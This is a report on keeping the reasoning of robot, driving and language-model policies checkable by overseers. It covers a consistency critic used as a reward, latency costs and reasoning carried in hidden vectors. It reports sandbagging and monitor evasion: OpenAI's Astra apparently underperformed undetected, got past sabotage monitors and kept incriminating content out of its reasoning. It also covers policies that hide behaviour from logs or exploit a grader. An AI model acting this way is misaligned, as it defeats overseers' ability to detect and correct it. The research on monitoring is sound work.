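Foutter and colleagues address this with a critic called Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a driving explanation and applies their five consistency checks. The checks run from the camera image through the description, justification and decision to the trajectory. The fifth, between the justification and the trajectory, matters because a car could change lanes as decided but in a way that makes no sense for the stated reason.

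To train the critic, the researchers collected explanations from human-driven examples and from a policy, and added others with planted contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every pair. On 100 explanations, its labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on unseen examples. It was least accurate, at 78%, on whether a justification followed from the description. Foutter and colleagues found that this was hard for both people and Gemini to label reliably.

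They then used the critic as part of the reward for a driving policy:

$$r = -\text{ADE}(a, a^{\star}) + \sum_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} \log c_\phi(u,v) + r_{\text{format}}$$

ADE is the average displacement error between the planned trajectory $a$ and the human driver's trajectory $a^{\star}$. $c_\phi(u,v)$ is the critic's probability that $u$ and $v$ are consistent, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the correct layout. The policy was trained on about 100,000 American driving scenes. The results below compare it with policies trained on other rewards, using about 20,000 German scenes that were not in its training data.

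| Training | Trajectory error | All five checks passed | Description fits scene | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for trajectory | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward for text that predicts the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Reward based on swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
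| Reward for trajectory and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper's headline faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the Pinocchio policy and the policies in the third and second rows, respectively. However, Pinocchio's trajectory error was about 4% higher than that of the policy rewarded for trajectory alone. The policy rewarded for matching expert reasoning did better on scene descriptions, which Foutter and colleagues attribute to the critic's weakness in that area.

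Rewarding only the trajectory raised consistency by 15.7 points. Most of the gain came from trajectories matching the text more often. The share of accurate scene descriptions hardly changed, and almost half still failed to match the scene. As with the language models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, an outcome reward made the reasoning text a somewhat better guide, even though the reward did not target this.

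The reward for text that predicts the answer partly resembles Anwar and colleagues' method, but consistency was slightly worse with it than with imitation alone. The two methods differ in many ways, and only Anwar and colleagues penalise changes to what a given text leads to. Text can also help to predict a trajectory without describing it correctly.

These results share a weakness because Gemini both produced the labels that trained Pinocchio and graded the finished policies. A policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would get the same high grade as one that had become more consistent. The human annotators checked Gemini on explanations collected before this training, so their agreement with it doesn't show which of these happened.

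Foutter and colleagues also tested rare events by using Gemini to edit hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, the policy rewarded only for its trajectory wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. A recent Alpamayo model planned to yield to the cyclist but steered without braking. The Pinocchio policy braked. Across all the scenes, the Pinocchio policy both recognised the hazard in its text and responded to it 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The paper's abstract reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about five scenes against three. Every policy failed to do both in more than nine scenes out of ten.

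### When the warning applies to robots

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, one part of the reward encouraged cheating and another punished text that revealed it, so the model could do well on both by cheating without saying so. A reward can also make the text match behaviour less closely when the model has nothing to hide. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for explanations that another model graded highly, the grades rose but the explanations agreed less with the car's trajectory.

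Pinocchio's reward is harder to earn through text alone, because three of its five checks compare the text with the scene or the trajectory. A car that writes "slow down" but speeds up loses reward, which it can recover by braking or by describing its actions more accurately. Either change helps an overseer. This kind of grounding answers the warning fairly well for statements about what is in front of the car and what the car is about to do.

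It works less well for statements about why the policy acted. Suppose a policy has learned to brake whenever the car ahead brakes, and it does so at a crossing where a pedestrian is also waiting. "Slowing for the pedestrian" fits the scene and the trajectory and would pass all five checks. The true explanation, "Slowing because the car ahead did", might get a lower score if the critic rates it as a poor reason to brake. The reward would then favour the explanation that sounds better over the true one, the problem language-model researchers warn about.

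Only an intervention, such as removing the pedestrian from the image to see whether the car still brakes, can distinguish these cases. The reward based on swapped reasoning was an attempt to train with interventions on the text, and the resulting policy was hardly more consistent than the one rewarded only for its trajectory. But the consistency checks don't measure whether the text controls the car, so that policy may have improved in a way the evaluation couldn't detect. Even a successful intervention test wouldn't show that the text mentions everything an overseer needs.

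Rewarding sensible-sounding reasoning may also harm monitoring less in robot policies than in language models. A robot policy's text mostly imitates captions written to sound sensible, so the reward removes little that a monitor could have used. This will change if developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, because the text could then reflect more of what the policy has learned from its rewards.

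Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one check out of training, preferably one that uses people or a model unrelated to the critic. If the critic's score keeps rising while the separate check stays flat, the policy is probably learning to exploit flaws in the critic. Developers should be most careful with rewards that penalise the text for mentioning something. For example, a company might train a home robot's policy not to write "pushing past the person" because it dislikes seeing that in the logs. If the robot still gets more reward for finishing quickly, it may keep pushing past people without mentioning it. The company can instead detect pushes with cameras and force sensors, and penalise the pushes rather than the text.

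## What readable reasoning costs in time and computing

Even after a developer has trained a policy to write informative text, every word the policy writes takes time and computing. The monitorability tax is the extra computing, longer wait for each answer or movement, or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep a system's reasoning checkable. With a language model, the developer can usually accept more computing, because a maths problem doesn't change while the model works on it. With a robot, the delay matters most, because the scene keeps changing while the policy writes.

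### Buying monitorability with computing

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) reports that a smaller language model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. This fits the circuit argument, since a smaller network can usually do less in a single pass and has to write down more of its work.

The extra computing depends on how many more tokens the smaller model needs. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the network. In an invented example, a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a model one-fifth its size needs 8,000. The small model then uses 8,000 ÷ 5 = 1,600 units of computing to the large model's 1,000, or 60% more. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, it would use less computing than the large model and also be easier to monitor.

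A robot developer could make the same exchange, but a small policy that wrote eight times as much would probably also move later.

### How text holds up a movement

Lu and colleagues divide a call of the policy into stages. $T_{\text{action}}$ is the time to encode the images, process the prompt and compute the movement. $T_{\text{reason}}$ is the time to generate the text, which takes one pass through the backbone for each token. If the action expert reads the text, it has to wait, so the time from observation to movement is

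$$T_{\text{action}} + T_{\text{reason}}$$

If the policy computes the movement first and writes while the robot carries it out, the time is

$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{reason}} - T_{\text{exec}})$$

where $T_{\text{exec}}$ is the execution window. Writing then delays the next call only if it takes longer than the movement does, and only by the difference.

The table gives their average times on one H100, a data-centre processor. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much longer each cycle of computing and moving becomes if the robot stands still while it computes.

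| Task | Execution window | No text | Text before action | Increase in cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMBench, Press Button | 6,972 ms | 170 ms | 236 ms | 1% |
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 800 ms | 127 ms | 220 ms | 10% |
| LIBERO | 250 ms | 147 ms | 495 ms | 88% |
| Closed-loop driving | 100 ms | 127 ms | 269 ms | a car can't stand still |

On LIBERO, the robot carries out five actions at 20 per second, which takes 250 ms. Without text, it then waits 147 ms for the next movement, so it is motionless 37% of the time. With text, it waits 495 ms and is motionless 66% of the time. *VLASH* (2025) calls this stop-and-go behaviour and notes that robots usually run this way.

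The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving. In the method *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes, the policy takes new images partway through a chunk and starts computing the next one while the robot carries out the remaining actions. By the time the new chunk is ready, the moments its first few actions were meant for have passed, so the robot skips those actions.

The LIBERO policies predict ten actions per chunk, or 500 ms of movement. Without reasoning text, computing a chunk takes about as long as three actions, which leaves seven usable, and the robot needs only five. With text, it takes 495 ms, so nearly the whole chunk is out of date before the robot can start on it. A developer could train the policy to predict longer chunks, but the robot would then always carry out movements planned from an image at least half a second old.

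Several methods help a robot switch smoothly from one chunk to the next, but *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that existing ones perform considerably worse on LIBERO when the delay is long. *VLASH* has the policy plan from an estimate of where the robot will be when the computation finishes, and the robot reacts up to 11.8 times faster than one that stops to compute. That should help with the robot's own movement, which is fairly predictable over half a second, but it doesn't help the policy anticipate other people's movements, such as someone reaching across the table.

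### Two metres of road

Each call in the driving test plans 6.4 seconds of driving, so the car always has a trajectory to follow. But while it waits for a new one, it follows a plan that doesn't take account of anything that has just happened. A call takes 127 ms for the policy that writes nothing and 269 ms for the policy that writes text first. At 50 km/h, a car would therefore travel 1.8 metres during a call without text and 3.7 metres during a call with text, a difference of about two metres.

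If calls run one after another, the worst-case delay is twice as long. When a cyclist swerves just after the cameras take an image, the policy has to finish the current call before it can start one that includes the swerve. The car can travel 7.5 metres before it responds if the policy generates reasoning text, and 3.5 metres if it doesn't.

The simulator required a new plan every 100 ms, and neither policy could produce one that quickly. Both still replanned at every step, so the simulator evidently waited for them. The driving results therefore leave out the harm that a late plan would do. The policy that reads its text had a slightly lower collision rate, but nobody has shown that this advantage would persist with another 142 ms of delay on a real road.

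### Making the same text faster

These delays are short compared with those of the first ECoT policies. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* reports that those policies produced 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, while the same architecture without reasoning text produced 3 to 4. Nearly all of the difference came from generating the reasoning text, which often runs to hundreds of tokens, while an action takes about seven.

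Better engineering recovers some of the lost speed while each action still depends on text about the current image. The ECoT policy reached 1 to 1.2 actions per second with optimised software on an H100. Duan and colleagues stored an ECoT policy's weights at lower numerical precision, which cut the time per step in simulation from 4,997 ms to 2,180 ms without reducing the average success rate.

Newer policies gain more speed by changing the design. The LIBERO policy that takes 495 ms has about a third as many parameters as OpenVLA, the 7-billion-parameter policy on which the original ECoT was built, and it writes its reasoning once per chunk of five actions instead of once per action. Writing readable text before every chunk now takes much less time, but so does acting without it, so acting with the text still takes 3.4 times as long on LIBERO.

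### Acting on older text

ECoT text is repetitive. Duan and colleagues compared successive passages in 1,110 robot episodes and found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next, while the lower-level fields changed more. Fast ECoT uses this repetition by splitting the passage into its fields and making each field, and the action, a separate request. Every request includes the current image and the text from the previous step, so the processor can work on all of them at once instead of one after another.

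This cut the time per step in simulation to 2,156 ms, about the same as lower precision did. A second version sends the action to the robot as soon as its few tokens are ready and finishes the text in the background. It took 686 ms per step in simulation. On a physical arm it took 716 ms, compared with 5,556 ms for ordinary ECoT. Duan and colleagues report this as a 7.5-fold speed-up. The physical robot succeeded in 70.0% of trials with this version and 64.0% with ordinary ECoT, although with 180 trials the difference could be chance.

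In both versions, the action depends on earlier text. The first version uses text that is one step old, and the second uses whatever is in the cache, some of which may be older. Someone reading the log of a Fast ECoT robot should therefore compare each movement with the text the policy had available at the time, not with the text it was writing. The delay also varied widely on the physical arm, with an average of 716 ms and a standard deviation of 529 ms, so some steps must have taken much longer than average.

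Other designs divide the work between a slow network that reasons and a fast one that moves. In *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), the backbone writes structured reasoning at a low rate, and an action head produces movements at a higher rate from the current images and the latest reasoning. The action head receives that reasoning as the vectors the backbone computed while writing it, so correcting a word in the text wouldn't change what the robot does unless the software ran the corrected text through the backbone again. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026), a large model updates a "semantic memory" that a small controller uses. How easily people could oversee such a system depends heavily on whether the memory holds sentences or vectors.

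Lu and colleagues object that these arrangements either leave some of the wait or make the controller act on an earlier observation. How much an older observation matters depends on what the text is about. If a planner takes half a second per passage and starts the next one immediately, the controller acts on text that describes the scene half a second to a second earlier. The instruction "put the bowl on the plate" will nearly always still apply by then, but "the gripper is above the bowl" may no longer be true. Fast ECoT's success rate fell most on the LIBERO suite that varies the objects, from 83% with the version that waits for its text to 75% with the background version. Duan and colleagues suspect the cause was out-of-date positions in the background version's text.

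This is fairly good for oversight, because an overseer mostly wants to read about goals, and a slow planner can supply those without much loss.

### Writing while the arm moves

TacitVLA writes its ledger entries while the robot is moving. On the RoboMME counting tasks, writing an entry takes 93 ms on average and took 180 ms at most, while the movement takes 800 ms. On RMBench, where a motion planner moves the robot through 32 target positions per call, writing an entry takes at most 1.1% of a window of 7 to 11 seconds. Writing never delayed a call in these tests.

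The main drawback for an overseer is that the robot writes the reasoning entry after it has started moving, so only later movements can depend on the entry. A monitor that reads "pour the water" after the robot has started to pour can stop the robot or warn someone, but it can't prevent the movement from starting.

A developer could use the same schedule to produce text purely for inspection. Lu and colleagues don't report how much time this would add, but their formula gives an estimate. On LIBERO, 345 ms of writing exceeds the 250 ms window by 95 ms, so the call would take about 240 ms instead of 147 ms. In driving, the call would take about 170 ms instead of 127 ms. Both calls would be much faster than if the model wrote the text first. Writing on every third call, or on a second processor, should remove most of the remaining delay, though the second processor would increase computing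 costs.

Generating readable reasoning may add little expense if a robot has its own processor, because the processor is already bought and would otherwise sit idle while the arm moves. This saving disappears if one server controls a whole fleet, because generating reasoning for one robot takes up time the server could use for another.

### Writing only when something is unusual

Most of what a robot does is routine, so a policy could skip written reasoning until it encounters something unfamiliar. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) estimates how complex the situation is and uses reasoning as a fallback when the estimate is high, without changing the underlying policy. OneTwoVLA, an earlier system, instead uses synthetic examples to train a single policy to decide when to reason.

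If the policy writes on a fraction $p$ of its calls, the average time per call is

$$T_{\text{action}} + p \, T_{\text{reason}}$$

Using the LIBERO times, if the policy writes text on one call in twenty, the average call takes 147 + 0.05 × 345, or about 164 ms, not counting the time needed to estimate complexity. The action can depend on current text, as in ordinary ECoT, only on the calls where the policy writes first.

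The average is a little misleading because the calls with text still take the full 495 ms, and they come when something unexpected has happened. The robot can wait that long when it finds an unfamiliar mug, but if a child runs into the kitchen, it should stop first and write afterwards.

The gaps in the record are a more serious problem for an overseer. A complexity estimate measures how hard a situation appears to be for the policy, not how dangerous it is for people. Moving a pan of hot oil past someone's arm might get a low estimate if the policy has already moved a thousand pans. A developer who wanted the text for safety would need a second trigger, such as a person within reach or a hazardous object in the gripper, and would have to accept more frequent delays.

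### When the robot has time to write

On slow tasks, writing out the reasoning adds almost no time, even if the action waits for the text. Press Button cycles last about seven seconds, and writing the text first makes them 1% longer. On the RoboMME counting tasks, computing the text and the movement together takes 220 ms, which fits into an 800 ms window if the robot computes during the previous movement. If speed is the only concern, a developer therefore has little reason to stop the action expert from reading the text on such tasks.

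Dropping the text can make a robot less capable. In the real-robot tests in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, the full ECoT policy outperformed two policies that had learned from the same text but didn't write it, though those two were about three times as fast. The researchers recommend full ECoT to anyone who wants the best performance and can tolerate the slower speed. For a robot that sorts objects on a table, which stay where they are until it moves them, writing the text may improve capability.

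Annotated training data is expensive, and developers who want the benefit of training on reasoning text have to pay for it whether or not the robot writes out its reasoning at run time. The expense is therefore hardly a reason to leave the text out.

Writing out reasoning before acting becomes impractical when a robot has to react faster than it can write. A glass that slips out of the gripper falls about 11 centimetres in 147 ms and 1.2 metres in 495 ms, assuming free fall. A policy that writes first would not have its response ready until after the glass had fallen from a kitchen counter to the floor. Catching, inserting a tight-fitting part and handling anything that slides or bends need corrections within a fraction of a second, and at the speeds Lu and colleagues measured, no policy could write a scene description before each correction. Writing text before every driving plan is also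 hard to justify at those speeds, because the policy already misses its deadline without text. Shorter text or faster hardware could change this, and a car could still write explanations less often than it plans.

Many household jobs combine slow and fast phases. Before a robot lifts a kettle of boiling water, it can spend half a second writing that it is about to pour and who is standing nearby, and a monitor can read this before anything irreversible happens. Once the water is flowing, the robot has to adjust the tilt continuously, so the action expert should work without waiting for text. A developer could require current text at the start of each subtask and let the robot move without new text until the subtask ends.

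## Reasoning in hidden vectors and images instead of text

Each word a robot writes before it moves delays it, so a designer may want to keep the intermediate steps without writing them out. In latent reasoning, a network carries its intermediate computation in numerical vectors that people cannot read directly. Developers of language models can also use latent reasoning, and since September 2026 safety researchers have been arguing about how far OpenAI has taken it with GPT-6 Astra.

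### Two ways to reason without words

When a language model writes a token, it reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024) skips this reduction for part of the reasoning and feeds the vector from the model's final layer back in as the next input. Bai, Lyu and colleagues adapt the idea to robots in *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026). They write that Coconut allows a richer internal search than written reasoning does, with a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

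Each of these vector thoughts adds a full pass through the network. With $L$ layers and $m$ thoughts before the next word, the longest path without readable text is

$$(m + 1) \times L$$

A 40-layer model that takes ten such thoughts has a path of 440 layers, and the architecture itself puts no limit on $m$.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped Transformers, repeat some of their layers instead. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, is the best-known example. The network sends each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces the next token. If it repeats the block $r$ times, the path is

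$$L_{\text{before}} + r \times L_{\text{block}} + L_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose a 40-layer model runs its middle 24 layers three times. It passes through 8 + 3 × 24 + 8 = 88 layers before it has to write a token, and then the count starts again. For this reason, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) finds looping less worrying than designs that carry a hidden state from token to token without limit.

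The count restarts only if early passes through the block can't use the vectors that later passes computed for earlier tokens. A designer might let the passes share those vectors to save memory. Information could then move from later passes back to early ones without becoming text, and the path could grow with every token.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a looped design. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Astra still writes a chain of thought, but the worry is that it could do more of its thinking between the words, in vectors, which is nicknamed "neuralese".

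OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model two days later, doesn't discuss architecture, but it states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

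The longer system card describes the decline more strongly, as a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. Financial Express reports that in some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no chain of thought and only called tools, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to check. The next version is even better at evading monitors in some tests, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

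OpenAI disputes the cause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder when he put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture. A few days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) listed three reasons, none of them looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

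Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which nearly confirms the looped design. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (October 2026) treats it as settled that OpenAI's models now compute for longer before each token. But Pachocki had only promised to share details of the architecture later, and without a description from OpenAI, the looped design is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

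### Whether the architecture matters

Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, considers looping a tiny tweak that doesn't necessarily obscure a model's reasoning. A good argument for this view is that a 32-layer network run twice is no deeper than a 64-layer network run once, which isn't usually considered a new kind of system.

A factor of two may still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that held over a wider range, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, because doubling the layers equals about 2.6 increases by a factor of 1.3, each of which doubles the task length. The estimate comes from experiments with several confounding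 factors, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Pachocki's comparison was also with GPT-4, a 2023 model, not with Sol.

Researchers disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger has proposed that a model relies primarily on text unless information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without becoming words. By his coarser way of counting, GPT-3 performs about 400 operations per token, so it could repeat that computation 250 times without producing text and still count as relying primarily on text. Geoffrey Irving has been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such limits, and reports that they consider a limit useful only if it is very low. He regards a depth in the hundreds as no real limit. If he means layers, π0.5 is already in that range, since information can pass through roughly 180 of its layers without becoming words.

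Greenblatt's main concern is how easily a developer could increase the depth. A statement about Astra's present depth doesn't rule out OpenAI raising it later with little or no extra training. Huginn shows that this can work, since it made use of 64 loops after training mostly on far fewer. But other looped models became unpredictable beyond the number of loops they had trained on, and the largest looped model in the open literature uses only two. These last findings come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, so they need some caution.

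The commercial incentive is uncertain too. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That is hard to reconcile with a long-standing finding, described in the same literature summary, that adding parameters improves a model more than adding loops when the computing power is equal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further with looping even if OpenAI didn't.

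Monitoring might have become harder without any of this. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues project from earlier trends that by 2030 models will be able to do 25 minutes' worth of reasoning without a chain of thought. They warn that monitoring could become much less effective even if models never reason in vectors. This supports Pachocki's account, but the two explanations are difficult to separate. If looping makes a network better at predicting text, its effect will look like improved pretraining, which is on his list. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's own November study does name architecture among the causes.

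### Why robot designers have more reason to drop the words

Robots have tighter time limits than language models, and papers on latent robot reasoning most often give delay as the reason for not reasoning in text. They also give two other reasons.

Words describe movement poorly. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that a written step such as finishing the first subtask covers many action chunks, so it helps little in choosing the next chunk. For example, the sentence "put the bowl on the plate" stays the same whether the gripper should next move two centimetres left or right, but a vector can represent that difference directly.

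Written reasoning also takes extra work in robotics because demonstrations seldom include it. Wu and colleagues avoid this work because their method learns its vectors from images, instructions and movements.

Bai and colleagues argue that a chain of thought helps a robot because it provides structured intermediate steps, not because those steps are in natural language. If they are right about performance, the words are only overhead to a roboticist. But without the words, an overseer loses the reasoning they could read. In their impact statement, Bai and colleagues identify no societal risk particular to the method, whereas OpenAI describes falling monitorability as a problem.

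### From written fields to vectors in LaRA-VLA

Bai and colleagues train their policy, LaRA-VLA, in three stages, during which it first learns to write out its reasoning and then learns to work without writing it. Before training, automatic tools annotate each demonstration with the current subtask, a box around the target object and the direction of movement. For "Place the potato inside the bowl", the subtask might be "carry the potato toward the bowl".

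In the first stage, the backbone writes all three fields. It also predicts how its own image encoder will represent the next camera image, and outputs the movement as tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

The terms penalise errors in the text, the predicted image representation and the action tokens.

The second stage removes the text one field at a time. The subtask goes first, then the box, then the movement description, and a single placeholder takes the place of each. The network can put whatever it likes in the placeholder's vector. By the end, the text term has gone and the loss is

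$$0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

so nothing requires the first vector to keep representing the subtask. It only has to help predict the next image and the movement.

The third stage replaces the action tokens with an action expert, which learns by flow matching to produce continuous movements from the vectors. For LIBERO, the stages take 5,000, 6,000 and 40,000 training steps.

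LaRA-VLA succeeds on an average of 97.9% of LIBERO tasks, with 96.4% on Spatial, 98.6% on Goal, 99.8% on Object and 96.6% on Long. The best policy in the comparison that doesn't reason averages 97.1%, so the benchmark is hardly useful for distinguishing them. In SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on real robot data, LaRA-VLA averages 68.8%. It succeeds 95.8% of the time at placing a spoon, 91.7% at placing an aubergine, 62.5% at placing a carrot and 25.0% at stacking blocks.

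Bai and colleagues trained other versions for SimplerEnv. The one with no reasoning scored 55.2%, the one with written reasoning 58.3%, and the one with vectors in place of the text 64.6%. Each average covers only 96 attempts, so the version with vectors succeeded six more times than the one with written reasoning, which succeeded three more times than the one with no reasoning. On a physical robot, LaRA-VLA completed 27 of 48 trials and GR00T N1.5, an existing policy that doesn't use the method, completed 23.

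The speed result is more convincing. A call takes 135 ms, compared with 4,434 ms for a 7-billion-parameter ECoT policy on the same type of processor, though part of that gain comes from a smaller network and a faster action expert. The policy keeps some intermediate computation and is still about as fast as a policy Lu and colleagues timed that writes no text.

The vectors also seem to affect the movement. When the researchers removed them at run time, success in SimplerEnv fell from 68.7% to 61.4%. Some of the drop could be because the policy had never learned to act without them.

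A person monitoring LaRA-VLA has no text to read. Plots show that the vectors for subtasks, boxes and movements form separate clusters, so an engineer can tell which kind of content a vector holds but not the content itself. Because the vectors began as replacements for annotated text, a developer could train a small network to recover the subtask from the first vector. This would be easy to add, but the action expert might not use the subtask that the network recovers.

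The policy also predicts how its encoder will represent the next camera image, so software could compare that prediction with the encoding of the real image a moment later. A large difference would mean that the scene hadn't changed as the policy predicted. An alarm based on this difference would come too late to prevent the first movement, but it might prevent the next one.

### Vectors that a second network has to use

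Wu and colleagues want robots to build on each other's reasoning through vectors, as people do through language. Their network produces a small set of thought vectors one after another, and each can use the earlier ones. An encoder compresses the thoughts into codes, a decoder expands the codes, and the action expert uses the result to produce the whole sequence of movements.

A second copy of the network, the teacher, tests the codes during training. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's. It receives the same codes, expands them with its own decoder and has to predict the same movements. The full loss is

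$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{wae}} + \lambda_{\text{verify}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}$$

The first term is the error in the movements. The middle term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution and penalises any change in the thoughts when the network compresses and expands them. The last term is the teacher's error on the same task.

The researchers tested the policy on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with π0.5 in brackets.

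| Suite | Objects look different | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 66.5 (66.0) | 15.5 (6.0) | 88.5 (91.0) | 28.5 (17.0) |
| Goal | 81.5 (90.0) | 36.0 (29.0) | 96.0 (95.0) | 33.0 (17.0) |
| Object | 93.0 (89.0) | 54.5 (19.0) | 99.0 (95.0) | 27.0 (10.0) |
| Spatial | 97.5 (99.0) | 51.0 (53.0) | 96.0 (97.0) | 60.0 (55.0) |

The average rises from 58.0% to 64.0%, with most of the gain on moved objects and changed tasks, where a policy can't succeed by repeating a memorised movement. Moved objects in the Object suite alone account for over a third of the total gain. Wu and colleagues report that average subtask success on two physical robots was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5. The policies differ in too many ways for this to show that reasoning in vectors works better than reasoning in text.

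The teacher's test, which Wu and colleagues call self-verification, checks only that the codes help to predict movements. The teacher is nearly the same network, so it could make good use of a code that no person would understand. If the demonstrations include a dangerous habit, codes that reproduce it well will also pass the test.

The researchers deliberately left out connections that would have let individual movements bypass the vectors, so the movements probably depend on the vectors more than AutoVLA's or ORION's depend on the meaning of their text. Overseers would like movements to depend on reasoning text in the same way. The researchers also designed the codes to pass between copies of a model. A fleet of robots that shared such codes would be communicating in a form people can't read, and Redwood Research asks AI companies to disclose whether their architectures allow this.

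### Translations, selected evidence and predicted images

Other designs keep something that people can read. Fast-ThinkAct (2026) compresses written reasoning into plan vectors that a model can turn back into words. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, it averages 89.7% on LIBERO and takes 805 ms per call. The words are translated from the plan, so editing them wouldn't change what the robot does. The translation might also sound sensible but misstate the plan.

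*VisualThink-VLA* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses visual evidence as its intermediate step. It leaves an existing policy, OpenVLA, unchanged and adds a module that supplies it with up to four kinds of evidence: the position of objects, their edges, recent motion and spatial relations. A small network called a router picks the kinds that seem useful for the current step, and another component turns them into vectors that the policy uses to choose its action. The researchers also tried depth and object outlines, but these rarely helped.

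On BridgeData V2, this takes 0.367 seconds per step, compared with 8.377 seconds for ECoT, a 22.8-fold speed-up. The ECoT figure is nearly twice the one in Bai and colleagues' test, so the speed-up depends a good deal on the set-up. Gao and colleagues also built a dataset for checking whether the policy depends on the evidence it selects, which few of the text-based methods include.

CoT-VLA (2025) generates an image of how the scene should look after the next movements, then generates those movements. Its success rates on the four LIBERO suites ranged from 69.0% to 91.6%, lower than those of most newer policies.

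| Method | What a person can read | Whether the readable part feeds the action | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA-VLA | Nothing directly | No readable part; the vectors feed the action | The subtask, target and direction it learned to write in training |
| Fast-ThinkAct | A translation of the plan vectors | No, the vectors do | Anything the translation misses |
| Continuous Reasoning | Nothing directly | No readable part; the vectors feed the action | Goal, reasons and planned route |
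| VisualThink-VLA | The kinds of evidence selected, and the detected objects and relations if the software logs them | Yes, as vectors | What the robot will do with the evidence, and why |
| CoT-VLA | A predicted image | Yes | The movement in between, its force and its purpose |

### Checking a picture or a path

People may find a picture or a drawn path easier to check than text, at least for hazards that involve space. Gao and colleagues cite research in which reasoning in images worked better than planning in text for spatial decisions. But that research concerns how well a model plans. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people spot flaws in a robot's plan more easily when it is shown in images, so the claim has to be judged on examples.

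Suppose a child's hand rests on the counter between the gripper and a plate. The sentence "pick up the plate" doesn't mention the hand. A predicted image shows the gripper holding the plate, perhaps with the hand beside it, but doesn't show how the gripper got there. A path drawn over the current camera image crosses the hand, and a person or a simple program could detect this immediately. But the path might pass 20 centimetres above the hand, which a line on a flat image can't show. Each point on the path needs a depth, and a time if the overseer wants to know how fast the arm will move.

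Pictures are less useful than words when the hazard depends on what something is. A picture of a robot stirring white powder into soup looks the same whether the powder is salt or dishwasher detergent. The words "add the detergent" would reveal the mistake if the policy had recognised the box and chosen it anyway, but neither the picture nor the words would help if it had mistaken the box for salt.

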